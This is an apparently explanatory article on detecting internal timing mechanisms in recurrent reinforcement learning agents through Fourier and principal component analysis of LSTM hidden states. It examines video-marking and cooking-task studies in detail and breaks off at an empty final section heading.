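# Finding internal clocks in trained agents by Fourier analysis of recurrent hidden states

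## From hidden states to a frequency spectrum

Fourier analysis of recurrent hidden states is a way to look for whatever a trained agent uses to keep time. Some agents have to act at intervals that nothing in their surroundings marks, such as pressing a button on every fourth frame of a video or returning to an oven when the soup is ready. When such an agent succeeds, something must track the passage of time, probably the network's memory, which is its recurrent hidden state. An analyst records the activity of that memory at each step of an episode, reduces its hundreds of values to a few curves, and uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly each curve repeats at each frequency. A peak at the frequency of the learned interval looks like a sign of an internal clock, but other things can produce the same peak.

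### Why timing needs memory

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation (such as a video frame or a map of a small kitchen), chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that actions with better results become more likely. The target interval T is the number of time steps that the agent has to learn to time.

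Suppose that T is four and that every frame looks the same. The agent should press at step four but not at step three. A feedforward network computes its output from the current observation alone, so it gives pressing the same probability at both steps. It can press at random, or constantly if wrong presses aren't penalized, but it can't wait for the right moment unless the agent's own movements change what it sees, in which case its position can stand in for the time. A recurrent network passes a vector of activations, the hidden state, from one step to the next and computes its outputs from that vector, so identical frames can lead to different actions when the hidden states differ.

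Knowing the time can matter even in tasks that don't seem to be about time. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid of which they saw only the part in front of them. Episodes ended after 32 steps, and the reward for success shrank with every step. A recurrent agent succeeded in 95.0% of episodes on new maps, compared with 67.0% for the same architecture trained with its memory erased before every step. Giving the memoryless version the current step number as an extra input raised its success rate to 91.5%. Most of the memory's value therefore came from knowing the time rather than remembering where the ball was. This is a single task with small networks and a reward that depends on time, so the proportion won't carry over to other agents.

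### How an LSTM carries time

The recurrent part of these agents is usually a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. At each step t it takes in a vector $x_t$ (the observation, after earlier layers have processed it) and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and computes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
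\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Training adjusts the weights in the matrices W and U and the vectors b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The vectors $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that the input gate controls how much new information enters the memory, the forget gate how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. The forget gate's name is confusing, because a value near 1 means that the network keeps nearly all of the old memory. The memory is a vector $c_t$, called the cell state. The network computes a separate vector from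 it, the hidden state $h_t$, which the later layers use to choose an action.

A network governed by these equations can keep time in at least two ways. One is a counter, also called a ramp, which is a quantity that rises or falls steadily. For example, if a unit's forget gate stays at 1 and the product of its input gate and candidate value $\tilde c_t$ stays at 0.1, its cell state rises by 0.1 at every step. Another is an oscillator, a group of units that cycles through a loop of states and returns to its starting state after T steps. The units can drive one another through this loop because $h_{t-1}$ feeds into every gate through the matrices U.

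The choice between the two vectors can affect whether an analysis finds a clock. The hidden state stays between −1 and 1, while the cell state can keep growing. If a cell counts 1, 2, 3, 4 with its output gate fully open, the hidden values are about 0.76, 0.96, 0.995 and 0.999. After the third step, the count is almost undetectable in the hidden state but still clear in the cell state. A slower counter would remain visible in both. The hidden state is easier to record in PyTorch, a common neural network library, because its LSTM layer returns the hidden state at every step but only the final cell state. Two studies that look at different vectors may therefore disagree about a mechanism even if neither has made a mistake.

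### What counts as an internal clock

In research on human and animal timing, "internal clock" often has a narrow meaning. *Flow of Time*, a review of how brains might perceive time, describes the most influential version, the pacemaker–accumulator model, in which a periodic process emits ticks, an accumulator counts them, and a later stage compares the count with one stored in memory. Other theories do not involve ticks. *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* contrasts ramping models, in which the firing rate of single neurons changes with elapsed time, with population clocks, in which no single neuron has to track time. Each neuron's activity may fluctuate erratically, but if it does so in the same way on every trial, the combined pattern across neurons identifies the moment.

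A broad definition works better for trained agents, because nobody knows in advance which solution training will find. Here an internal clock is a variable inside the agent that tracks elapsed time or phase (the position within a repeating cycle) and that the agent uses to act. This includes counters as well as oscillators. Ben Deverett and colleagues used the word in this broad sense in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019). They summarised 128 cell-state units in a single curve that encoded the interval, and called the result "a form of clock".

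Both halves of the definition are needed, and they require different evidence. Reveron-Fonseca fitted a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the current step number from the hidden state. It reached an R² of 0.84, so it accounted for 84% of the variation in the step number. But a probe on the same network with its initial random weights reached 0.52, because a recurrent state drifts as inputs accumulate in it. The hidden state therefore carries a good deal of information about time before the agent has learned anything, and finding that information in a trained network is little evidence of what the agent does with it.

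The experiment with the extra input gives better evidence about whether the agent uses timing information. The agent lost 28 percentage points without its memory, and the step number alone restored 24 of them, so the memory was mostly useful for tracking time. This doesn't prove that the agent acted on the particular signal the probe detected. Testing that would require altering the signal inside the running network and checking whether the agent acted earlier or later.

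### From a recording to a few curves

The analysis starts with one episode of N steps from an agent whose LSTM has d hidden units. Stacking the hidden states gives an N × d matrix X, with one row per time step and one column per unit. The analyst first subtracts each column's mean over the episode, which gives the centred matrix $\tilde X$. Without this step, units that stay at a high constant value could dominate the analysis.

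A few hundred curves are hard to read, and many of them are near copies of each other. Principal component analysis, or PCA, replaces them with weighted sums of units, chosen to capture as much variance as possible. It begins with the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together, and finds that matrix's eigenvectors:

$$
C = \frac{1}{N-1}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X, \qquad C v_j = \lambda_j v_j, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots
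$$

Each eigenvector $v_j$ is a list of d weights. Multiplying the data by it gives the curve of the j-th principal component over the episode, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ gives that curve's share of the total variance:

$$
z_j = \tilde X v_j, \qquad \text{share}_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_l \lambda_l}
$$

PC1 is the curve with the largest share of the variance. PC2 captures the most of what remains, with weights at right angles to those of PC1, and later components follow the same pattern. A 20-step episode yields at most 19 components with nonzero variance, however many units the network has, because 20 centred points span at most 19 dimensions.

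PCA ranks curves by size, regardless of whether the policy uses them, so the agent may ignore a large PC1 while a much smaller component triggers the action. Studies also differ in whether they apply PCA before the Fourier transform. Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, transformed the first principal components of agents that cooked soup on a hidden timer. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained an agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. They transformed each of its 256 hidden units directly and ran PCA as a separate analysis. Direct transforms avoid any distortion that PCA might introduce, but they leave 256 spectra to examine.

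### From a curve to a spectrum

Write $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_{N-1}$ for the values of one component over the episode. The discrete Fourier transform turns these N numbers into N others:

$$
y_m = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} z_t\, e^{-2\pi i m t/N}, \qquad P_m = |y_m|^2
$$

For each whole number m, the formula compares the curve with a cosine and a sine that complete exactly m cycles in the episode. It multiplies them step by step and adds up the products. If the curve rises and falls in time with those waves, the products pile up and $|y_m|$ is large. If it doesn't, they largely cancel. The power $P_m$ drops the information about where in its cycle the rhythm started, and a plot of $P_m$ against frequency is the power spectrum. The analyst then marks the target frequency, 1/T cycles per step, and checks whether a peak stands there. (The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which most papers mention, is an efficient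 way of computing the same thing.)

The spectrum has values only at certain frequencies, called bins. Bin m is at frequency m/N, so neighbouring bins are 1/N apart, and a longer episode gives a finer spectrum. The highest visible frequency is 0.5 cycles per step, a rhythm that alternates at every step, because anything faster would look like a slower rhythm when sampled once per step. An agent with a target interval of two steps has its target frequency exactly at this limit. For a curve of real numbers, the bins above N/2 mirror those below.

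The height of a peak also depends on how the transform is scaled. Heinzel, Rüdiger and Schilling (2002), in *Spectrum and spectral density estimation by the Discrete Fourier transform (DFT)*, a practical guide written for gravitational-wave detectors, list three common definitions of the transform that differ only in a scaling factor. With the definition above, a sine wave of amplitude A whose frequency falls exactly on a bin gives $|y_m| = AN/2$, so the raw peak grows with the length of the recording. Two agents' peak heights can be meaningfully compared only if both spectra have the same scaling.

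### Two agents, two recordings

The video agent of Pednekar and colleagues had a target interval of four steps and episodes of 20 steps. The frequency bins are therefore 0.05 cycles per step apart, and the target frequency of 0.25 falls on bin 5 because an episode holds exactly five intervals. A cosine with a height of 1 and a period of four steps repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0. Over 20 steps, its transform has a magnitude of 10 at bin 5 and zero at all other bins up to the highest frequency. The bins are coarse, however. Those next to bin 5 correspond to periods of 5 and about 3.3 steps, so a recording this short can't cleanly separate a rhythm of 4 steps from one of 4.2.

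In the cooking task of Pednekar and colleagues, the analysed recording had 100 steps, so the frequency bins were 0.01 cycles per step apart. One of the target intervals was eight steps, which corresponds to a frequency of 0.125. No bin has that frequency, because it falls midway between bin 12 (0.12) and bin 13 (0.13).

A perfect sine wave with a period of eight steps then shows up as two equal peaks, at bins 12 and 13, each about 64% of its true height. Power is the square of the height, so each bin shows about 41% of the power of a single centred peak. The remaining power ends up in bins further away, with bins 11 and 14 each showing about a fifth of the true height. Engineers call this leakage. As Heinzel and colleagues explain, the transform works as if the recording repeated forever, end to end. After twelve and a half cycles, the end of the wave doesn't join up with its beginning, and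 that jump spreads power across the whole spectrum.

The usual remedy is to multiply the curve by a window, a set of weights that rises smoothly from zero and falls back again, so that the two ends meet. A common choice is the Hann window:

$$
w_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi t}{N}\right)\right]
$$

With this window, and after rescaling for the weights, a wave midway between two bins loses only about 15% of its height. But the peak also widens from 0.88 bins to 1.44 at half power, which makes two neighbouring rhythms harder to tell apart. The effect varies across the four target intervals in the cooking study. The heights below are for a pure sine wave, measured at its nearest bin in a recording of 100 steps.

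| Target interval (steps) | Target frequency | Position in bins | Height without window | Height with Hann window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.143 | 14.29 | 87% | 95% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 12.50 | 64% | 85% |
| 9 | 0.111 | 11.11 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 10.00 | 100% | 100% |

Four agents with equally strong rhythms would thus produce unwindowed peaks of four different heights, and the agent with the eight-step interval would appear to have the weakest rhythm. Cutting the recording to a whole number of intervals also avoids this problem. With 96 steps instead of 100, the eight-step interval fits exactly twelve times, so its frequency falls exactly on bin 12.

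Slow drift also causes leakage, because a component that climbs through the whole episode puts power into the lowest bins, where it can hide a slow rhythm. Heinzel and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting a straight line from the data first. This is sound advice for a laser interferometer but risky for an agent, since a steady climb may be the counter the analyst hopes to find.

### Harmonics

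A repeating curve that isn't a pure sine wave produces more than one peak in the spectrum. It has a basic frequency, the reciprocal of its period, and harmonics, which are further components at two, three or more times that frequency. *Understanding Harmonic Structures Through Instantaneous Frequency* defines harmonics partly by their whole-number frequency ratios and constant phases. The phases stay constant relative to each other because the components together make up one waveform.

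If a unit in the video agent repeatedly counts 0, 1, 2, 3, its spectrum over 20 steps has its largest peak at exactly 0.25, the target frequency, and another with half the power at 0.5. Apart from its mean, any curve that repeats exactly every four steps can have power only at these two frequencies. A peak at 1/T is therefore compatible with a counter that resets, an oscillator, or a single spike at the moment of action. The size of the harmonics hints at the shape, but looking at the curve itself is easier.

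Harmonics can also produce a peak at the target frequency when nothing in the network has that period. An agent that cooks for eight steps may need another eight to deliver the soup and fetch the next onion. Its trial cycle then repeats every 16 steps, so its fundamental frequency is 1/16. The second harmonic is 2/16, or 0.125, which is the target frequency for an interval of eight steps.

Neuroscientists have the same trouble with brain recordings. *Novel cyclic homogeneous oscillation detection method* describes a slow, non-sinusoidal rhythm from the human auditory cortex that produced several spectral peaks, one of them at three times the fundamental frequency. The researchers found that the fast component kept a fixed phase relative to the slow one and concluded that the two peaks belonged to a single oscillation. The same check is possible on an agent's hidden state, but it is less decisive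 if every trial restarts the network's activity, because two separate rhythms that restart together can also keep a fixed relative phase.

### What a peak leaves open

A clear peak at 1/T in the spectrum of PC1 has several possible explanations. The network may contain a clock, either an oscillator or a counter that resets, and the agent may act on it. The input may repeat every T steps and drive the hidden state at that frequency. The agent's behaviour may repeat every T steps for reasons unrelated to timing, and the resulting changes in its observations may drive the hidden state at that frequency. Or the analysis may have produced the peak, since the principal components of random data can also oscillate.

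## An agent that marks every fourth frame of a video

Pednekar and colleagues' video agent produced about as clear a peak as this method can give. The task was also simple enough to rule out some other explanations for the peak.

### The task and the network

The agent watched a randomly chosen run of consecutive frames from a single video, one frame per time step. At each step it chose "Go" or "Interval". Both actions moved on to the next frame, but "Interval" also marked the end of an interval. Pednekar and colleagues trained separate agents for target intervals of two, three, four and five steps. Each episode lasted 5T steps, where T is the target interval, which left room for five marks. A correct mark scored +1, a wrong or missed mark scored -1, and all other steps scored 0, so the best possible total was 5.

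These penalties make it impossible to do well without timing. With T = 4, an episode has five steps at which the agent should mark and 15 at which it shouldn't. An agent that marks at random with probability p at every step collects on average

$$
5\,[\,p-(1-p)\,] - 15p = -5-5p .
$$

It therefore does best by never marking, for a total of −5. An agent that scores close to 5 must be telling the fourth step apart from the other three.

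Both actions lead to the same next frame, so the agent cannot influence what it sees. Its behaviour therefore cannot cause a peak by changing its observations.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) extracted visual features from each frame and passed them to an LSTM with 256 hidden units. A linear layer then turned the hidden state into a score for each action. A parallel value network estimated future reward, but the analysis covers only the network that chose the actions. Training used a recurrent version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) from the open-source library Stable-Baselines3. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The library's standard recurrent policy, defined in sb3-contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.recurrent.policies*, resets the LSTM's hidden and cell states to zero at the start of each episode.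 An agent with this policy therefore always begins from the same internal state and needs no signal to start the first interval.

### The peak at 0.25

Pednekar and colleagues write in the text that "most" of the four-step agent's hidden units oscillated at 0.25 cycles per step, but in the figure caption they write "all". Agents trained on other intervals gave similar results at their own target frequencies. For the two-step agent, the oscillation is a switch between two values at every step.

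Pednekar and colleagues also compared the size of each unit's oscillation with its weight in the final layer. Units whose weight for "Interval" was more than two standard deviations above the mean had larger oscillations at a frequency of 0.25, and their activity peaked on every fourth step. They concluded that units oscillating at the target frequency most strongly influenced the decision to mark.

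Their comparison group is harder to interpret. They describe it as the units whose weight magnitudes for both actions are low, more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, that group would be empty, because the smallest possible magnitude, zero, is only about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. The scores must come from an unusual distribution of weights or from some other calculation. This problem doesn't affect the contrast between the strongly weighted units and all the rest.

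PCA gave a similar result. The first component (PC1) explained 56% of the variance and repeated every four steps, and PC2 also oscillated. Pednekar and colleagues write in the text that the two components together explain 86% of the variance, but the figures in the caption, 56% and 28%, add up to 84%. Rounding can't explain the difference, so one of the numbers is probably wrong, though the argument doesn't depend on which.

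A hidden state that repeated exactly every four steps would visit only four points, which span at most three dimensions after centring. Three principal components would then capture all the variance, however many units the network had and whatever mechanism moved it between points, so a large PC1 is less surprising than it may look. Two components captured 84% or 86% of the variance, which suggests that the hidden state came fairly close to such a four-step loop. The remaining variance includes any third component of the loop, the effect of the changing frames and the network's initial settling.

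### Why success guarantees a peak

There is a more basic problem with reading the peak as evidence of a particular kind of clock: an agent that succeeds at this task can't avoid having one. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden units for each action. Let w be the weights for "Interval" minus the weights for "Go", and let b be the difference between the two constant terms. The agent prefers to mark whenever

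$$
g_t = w\cdot h_t + b > 0 .
$$

A successful agent has a positive $g_t$ at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 and a negative one everywhere else. Write $G_1, G_2, G_3$ and $G_4$ for the average of $g_t$ at the first, second, third and fourth step of the cycle. Over 20 steps, the Fourier transform of $g_t$ at the target frequency of 0.25 works out as

$$
y = \sum_{t=1}^{20} g_t\,e^{-2\pi i t/4} = 5\,\big[(G_4-G_2)+i\,(G_3-G_1)\big].
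$$

$G_4$ is positive and $G_2$ is negative, so $G_4 - G_2$ is positive and y can't be zero. The constant b cancels over whole cycles, so y is a weighted sum of the hidden units' transforms. At least one unit must therefore have power at 0.25.

The calculation makes no assumption about how the network keeps time. It would apply equally to an oscillator, a counter that resets every four steps, or a network that read the time from a clock in the corner of the video.

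The result also holds at exactly 1/T for intervals of two and three steps. For intervals of five or more steps, the power at 1/T can in principle vanish, but then there must be power at a harmonic. In general, this is because the average of $g_t$ differs between positions in the cycle, and a pattern that varies over T steps must have power at some multiple of 1/T.

The guarantee covers only the presence of some power at these frequencies. It doesn't require most units to oscillate or PC1 to have the target period, because a single weakly oscillating unit with a large weight would be enough. The widespread rhythm in the video agent is therefore a real finding, though it isn't hard to explain. The units drive one another, so a rhythm in a few of them easily spreads. The agent was also rewarded only for timing, so training put little pressure on it to store anything else in memory.

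The link between weights and oscillations is also weak evidence of mechanism. The weighted sum must be higher on every fourth step for the agent to mark on time, so units with large positive weights will tend to peak on those steps.

The repetition in the task may also explain why studies appear to disagree. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, the agent's cell state rose and fell like a counter, but the agent reproduced only one interval per trial. If an agent with the same kind of counter had to mark five intervals in a row, its activity would also repeat, and its spectrum would have a peak.

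### Starting the rhythm with a red frame

In a second version of the task, the agent had to wait for a cue, a red frame partway through the video, before it began timing. Every action earned zero before the cue, and the usual rewards applied after it. Pednekar and colleagues doubled the episode to 10T steps and varied the position of the cue. For T = 4, the cue came no earlier than a third of the way through the 40 steps and always left room for at least four intervals.

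They then took separate spectra for the parts of the episode before and after the cue. Before the cue, the hidden units oscillated weakly at frequencies unrelated to the target. After it, the same units oscillated strongly at about 0.25. PC1, which accounted for 37% of the variance over the whole episode, changed its pattern at the red frame and then repeated every four steps. The shift appeared in several runs with different cue positions.

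The word "approximately" probably reflects the length of the recordings. With 16 to 26 steps left after the cue, neighbouring frequency bins are 0.04 to 0.06 cycles per step apart, and 0.25 falls exactly on a bin only when the number of steps is a multiple of four. The spectrum of a perfect four-step rhythm would therefore often peak slightly away from 0.25.

The LSTM has no built-in tendency to oscillate at 0.25 whenever it watches a video, because the rhythm was absent for at least the first third of the episode. The agent also can't be following a fixed schedule from the start of the episode, because it couldn't predict when it would have to begin timing. It must start or reset something when it sees the cue.

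But the experiment doesn't separate the rhythm from the behaviour. Nothing in training encouraged the agent to mark at regular intervals before the cue, so $g_t$ only had to repeat after it. The calculation above predicts that a peak will appear exactly when successful marking begins, whatever mechanism produces the marking.

Pednekar and colleagues suggest that the reward structure drove the change at the cue. This is plausible as an explanation of training, because the agent learned from rewards what the red frame meant. Within an episode, a simpler explanation is the red frame itself, since it is conspicuous and the network can learn to switch its activity when it appears.

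### Taking away the changing picture

The strongest test in the study does not require a Fourier transform. Pednekar and colleagues showed the trained agent videos it had never seen, including one in which nothing changed and one made of random frames. They measured each video's mean absolute frame difference, which is how much the pixels change on average from one frame to the next.

| Test video | Mean absolute frame difference | Average reward (maximum 5) |
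|---|---|---|
| Blank or constant | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Other video | 3.38 | 4.99 |
| Other video | 4.05 | 4.66 |
| Other video | 4.35 | 4.69 |
| Other video | 4.60 | 4.69 |
| Other video | 4.85 | 4.96 |
| Other video | 5.16 | 4.59 |
| Other video | 12.11 | 4.76 |
| Random frames | 34.7 | 4.35 |

The agent did well on all of them, losing only 0.65 points per episode even on random frames. An agent that marks one step late loses three points compared with marking correctly, because it misses the right step and marks a wrong one. A loss of 0.65 points is therefore equivalent to about one late mark every five episodes.

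Pednekar and colleagues write that performance fell slightly on videos with larger frame differences. That trend comes almost entirely from the videos at the two extremes. Among the seven videos in between, the rank correlation between frame difference and reward is only about −0.2, and the agent earned a higher reward on the video with a difference of 12.11 than on four videos with much smaller differences. Something other than the amount of pixel change must explain why the agent did worse on some videos than on others.

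The agent's perfect score on constant frames shows that it has an internal clock in the broad sense. The frames are identical and its actions can't change them, so it can tell the fourth step from the third only by the LSTM's own state. This conclusion follows from the agent's behaviour and the structure of the network, and doesn't depend on spectral analysis.

This assumes that the LSTM receives no signal other than the current frame. Pednekar and colleagues define the observation as the current frame, but later list "the corresponding reward" among the agent's inputs. If the reward entered the network, the agent would receive a +1 after every correct mark, even on a blank video. It would still have to time the three steps in between, but the reward could correct its timing in every cycle and would add an external rhythm at 0.25 cycles per frame. The previous action, if it were also an input,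 could serve as a similar reference point.

The standard policy in sb3-contrib gives the LSTM only features of the observation, with no separate input for past actions or rewards. A custom environment like this one could include them in the observation, but here the observation is defined as a single frame. The reward was therefore probably used only to train the agent, not as an input to the network.

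The constant-frame test doesn't identify the type of clock, since both an oscillator and a counter that resets after four steps would pass it. An episode of 20 steps is also too short to show that the rhythm would last. The network might repeat a closed loop indefinitely, oscillate with slowly fading strength, or pass through 20 different states that training had shaped to give five correct marks. Running the agent for several hundred constant frames would show whether the rhythm persists, which is one of the criteria for an endogenous rhythm. The spectra from the test videos don't help. Pednekar and colleagues report that these spectra had peaks at the same frequencies with different heights, but did not publish them.

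Altering only PC1 while the network runs would test whether its rhythm is part of the clock. If an analyst set PC1 to the value it normally has one step earlier, and the agent then marked one step late, this would be good evidence that it is. If the marks stayed on time, PC1 would be a by-product of the clock or a copy of it. Erasing the whole state at every step, as Reveron-Fonseca did with the agent that looked for a red ball, would be uninformative on constant frames, because the agent would be certain to fail.

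### The agents that failed to learn

Pednekar and colleagues also trained three agents from scratch, one on blank frames, one on a constant frame and one on random frames, with the same architecture and amount of training as before. All three failed to learn the task. Yet the original agent scored a perfect 5.00 on constant frames, so the network can keep time without a changing picture, and the difficulty must lie in learning to do so.

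The researchers propose that the agent extracts information about time from a coherent video during training and later internalizes the mechanism. They compare this with circadian clocks, the roughly 24-hour rhythms of living things. These clocks probably evolved in response to day and night, and in some species they continue in constant darkness. The researchers present the comparison as a hypothesis and say the two processes aren't directly analogous.

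The video's role is still unclear. Each training clip began at a random point, so no particular image could reliably indicate the fourth frame. A gradually changing picture might keep the hidden state of an untrained network moving, which would make successive steps easier to tell apart. On constant frames, the difference between successive states of an untrained LSTM with its gates about half open roughly halves at each step, and after eight or ten steps the states are nearly identical. On random frames, the state keeps changing, but the changes have little to do with elapsed time. This explanation would fit all three failures, but nobody has tested it on this agent.

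The reward scheme is another possible explanation. As long as an agent with T = 4 can't keep track of time, every mark lowers its expected reward, so training pushes it towards never marking. Once it has almost stopped marking, it rarely receives the +1 that could teach it when to mark. An agent that finds a useful timing signal early can avoid this, and a coherent video might help only by speeding up that discovery. If the failed agents ended up with rewards close to −5, this would be the more likely explanation.

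Learning to keep time seems to take extra training in at least one other task. Reveron-Fonseca's memoryless agent, when given the step number, learned to find the ball after a median of 120,000 interactions with the environment. The ordinary LSTM, which had to track time for itself, needed 175,000. The three failures in the video task may therefore have happened because the agents learn slowly, rather than because the task is impossible. They could also be partly bad luck, since there was only one agent for each type of video. Longer training and repeated runs with different initial weights would test both explanations.

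### The striatal beat frequency model

Pednekar and colleagues compare their agent's solution with the striatal beat frequency model, an account of interval timing in the brain that Matell and Meck set out in 2000. In this model, neurons in the cortex oscillate at different frequencies. A burst of dopamine at the start of a trial synchronizes them, and they then gradually drift out of step, so that a particular set of them peaks together at any later moment. Neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, receive input from many cortical neurons and fire when enough of them are active at once. When a reward arrives at the end of the interval, another burst of dopamine adjusts the connections so that the striatal neurons respond to the set of cortical neurons peaking at that moment.

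The agent resembles the brain model in two ways. The LSTM's activity changes at the start of the timing period, as the red-frame experiment shows, and a separate downstream part uses that activity to respond at the right time. This part is the final layer in the agent and the striatum in the brain model.

Pednekar and colleagues concede two differences. First, dopamine synchronizes the cortical neurons without changing the frequency or strength of their oscillations, whereas the agent's hidden units change in both frequency and strength when timing begins. Second, the striatal neurons fire when the largest number of cortical neurons peak together, while the agent marks a frame when the weighted sum for "Interval" exceeds the one for "Go". They call the analogies exploratory and add that two systems can reach similar solutions by different mechanisms.

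A further difference seems more important. In the beat frequency model, no cortical neuron has to oscillate at the frequency of the interval. Take two oscillators with periods of three and four steps. They peak together only once every 12 steps, so the sum

$$
g_t = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi t}{3}\right)+\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi t}{4}\right)-1.5
$$

is positive at steps 12, 24, 36 and so on, and negative at all others. An agent with this $g_t$ would time an interval of 12 steps perfectly. Yet its spectrum would have peaks at 1/3 and 1/4, which are harmonics of 1/12, and nothing at the target frequency of 1/12. An analyst who looked only there would miss the clock.

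The video agent shows the opposite pattern, with nearly every unit oscillating at the target frequency. It is therefore a poor match for the beat code that gives the model its name. A network can build a four-step loop directly, so it may not need a beat code for such a short interval.

### Later work by the same group

In the group's cooking study, Pednekar and colleagues found more complex oscillations and called for further analysis.

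In *Chronocooked*, a newer project that concentrates on behaviour, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) created a set of cooking tasks to compare how different networks keep time. An agent puts an onion in an oven and must judge when the soup is done, with no visible timer. They tested a CNN without memory, an LSTM, and a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), a biologically inspired design. In the strictest version, the agent earned the full reward only if it took out the soup at exactly the target step. All the LSTM models learned at least one exact interval, while the CTRNN models failed even with one.

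These results make it less likely that an unchanging picture alone prevented the video agents from learning, since the oven looks the same throughout the wait. The comparison is inexact because a cooking agent can move around while it waits and use its position to track time. One run of the memoryless CNN also solved the exact version, which suggests that movement can sometimes replace memory. Pednekar and colleagues list the lack of a neural analysis as a limitation of the benchmark, so the benchmark provides no new test of the peak in the video agent.

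## Cooking agents whose spectra did not reveal a clock

Unlike the video agent, which only had to keep time, most agents have to fit timing into other work, so a recording of their hidden states also contains the rhythm of that work. Pednekar and colleagues had this problem with agents that cook soup. They started from the finding that people tend to produce intervals that are too long when they do another mental task at the same time. They trained agents with and without a second task, compared their timing, and then searched the LSTM for a clock that might explain the difference.

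### The hidden oven timer

The kitchen is a simplified version of the cooking environment Overcooked, a five-by-three grid with an onion dispenser, an oven and a delivery counter. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with an object next to it. It has to fetch an onion, put it in the oven, take out the soup and deliver it. Each delivery earns a reward of +1 and starts a new trial. An episode lasts 100 steps, so a faster agent can deliver more soups.

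The soup takes T steps to cook, with target intervals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 steps. Interacting with the oven before the soup is ready has no effect. The agent observes the layout of the kitchen, its own position, whether the oven is on, and whether it's carrying an onion or a soup. The oven looks the same whether the soup is ready or still cooking, and it stays on until the agent takes the soup out.

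In the dual-task version, an extra counter shows numbers between 1 and 10 during the first four steps of cooking. The agent should choose "interact" if the number is below 5 and "wait" otherwise, and each correct answer earns another +1. Pednekar and colleagues trained eight agents, one for each combination of task and target interval, for 100,000 steps each. Each agent had an LSTM with 256 hidden units.

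### Later checks in the dual task

To measure timing, the researchers recorded the "first oven check", the number of steps the soup has been cooking when the agent first tries to take it out. A check before step T counts only if the agent keeps interacting without a break until the soup is ready. The researchers took this persistence to mean that the agent had judged that the time was up.

Over 25 episodes per agent, the average first check came later in the dual task at every target interval (p < 0.001 each time). The direction matches the human finding, but all the checks behind each average come from one network. The p-values are therefore evidence that two particular networks differ, not that another pair trained from different initial weights would differ in the same way. All four pairs differ in the same direction, but this would happen one time in eight if the direction were random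 in each pair.

The number task could also delay the first check without affecting the agent's sense of time. An agent that answers correctly has to wait whenever the number is 5 or more. If all ten numbers are equally likely, four in a row will be below 5 in only 2.6% of trials, so the agent can hardly ever begin an unbroken series of checks at the start of cooking, whereas a single-task agent can begin one at any moment. A control task that kept the agent equally busy for four steps, but without any numbers to compare, would separate this effect from interference with timing. This delay can't explain checks later than T, however, because the agent always had time to reach the oven at least one step before the soup was ready.

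Another possibility is that the dual-task agents were less competent. At T = 10 the dual-task agent made only about 53% as many soups, although Pednekar and colleagues describe the performance of the two groups as comparable. Even without walking, a trial at T = 10 takes at least 13 steps: ten to cook, and one each to deliver the soup, pick up an onion and put it in the oven. An agent that makes 53% as many soups therefore takes at least 11 extra steps per soup. Some of that delay may come from slow deliveries or wandering rather than late checks. The dual-task agents also had a harder job to learn in the same 100,000 steps. For a similar oven task in *Chronocooked*, Pednekar and colleagues trained their agents for 900,000 steps.

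### An agent that just kept pressing

The researchers also removed the LSTM from one agent. It still learned the single task. It put the onion in the oven and chose "interact" at every step until the soup came out. The agent was not penalized for trying early, so it got the soup at the first possible moment without keeping time.

The pressing agent is a counterexample to Pednekar and colleagues' claim that accurate timing is "essential for optimal performance". Unlike the video agent's success, success at this task is therefore not evidence of a clock. It also doesn't guarantee a spectral peak, because a cooking agent's output can stay the same throughout the wait.

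It's surprising, then, that the agents with an LSTM waited before checking. The likely cause is a training bonus for unpredictable actions, which was meant to encourage exploration and made the agents move around while the soup cooked. An agent that can tell that the soup won't be ready for several steps loses nothing by moving at random, as long as it gets back in time. An agent without memory can't tell, so it has to keep pressing. The bonus would therefore give recurrent agents a mild incentive to track time. Training agents with different sizes of bonus would test this.

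The difference between agents with and without memory appeared again in *Chronocooked*, where Pednekar and colleagues trained four copies of each model on target intervals from 4 to 24 steps. The model without memory started checking almost immediately at every interval. LSTMs with 125 or 256 hidden units waited until close to the target, and they waited longer when the target was longer, though their average waits often differed from the target. This is better evidence that recurrent agents track elapsed time than the spectra in the earlier study.

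The agent may still not be keeping time internally, because a fixed series of movements could serve as a timer. Pednekar and colleagues therefore counted how many different action sequences each model used during the wait, across eight to twelve starting positions. The larger LSTMs used many, which the researchers take as a sign of internal timing. But an agent could also have learned a separate fixed routine for each starting position. Repeating the test several times from the same position, with some randomness in the agent's actions, would tell these possibilities apart.

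### What the spectra contained

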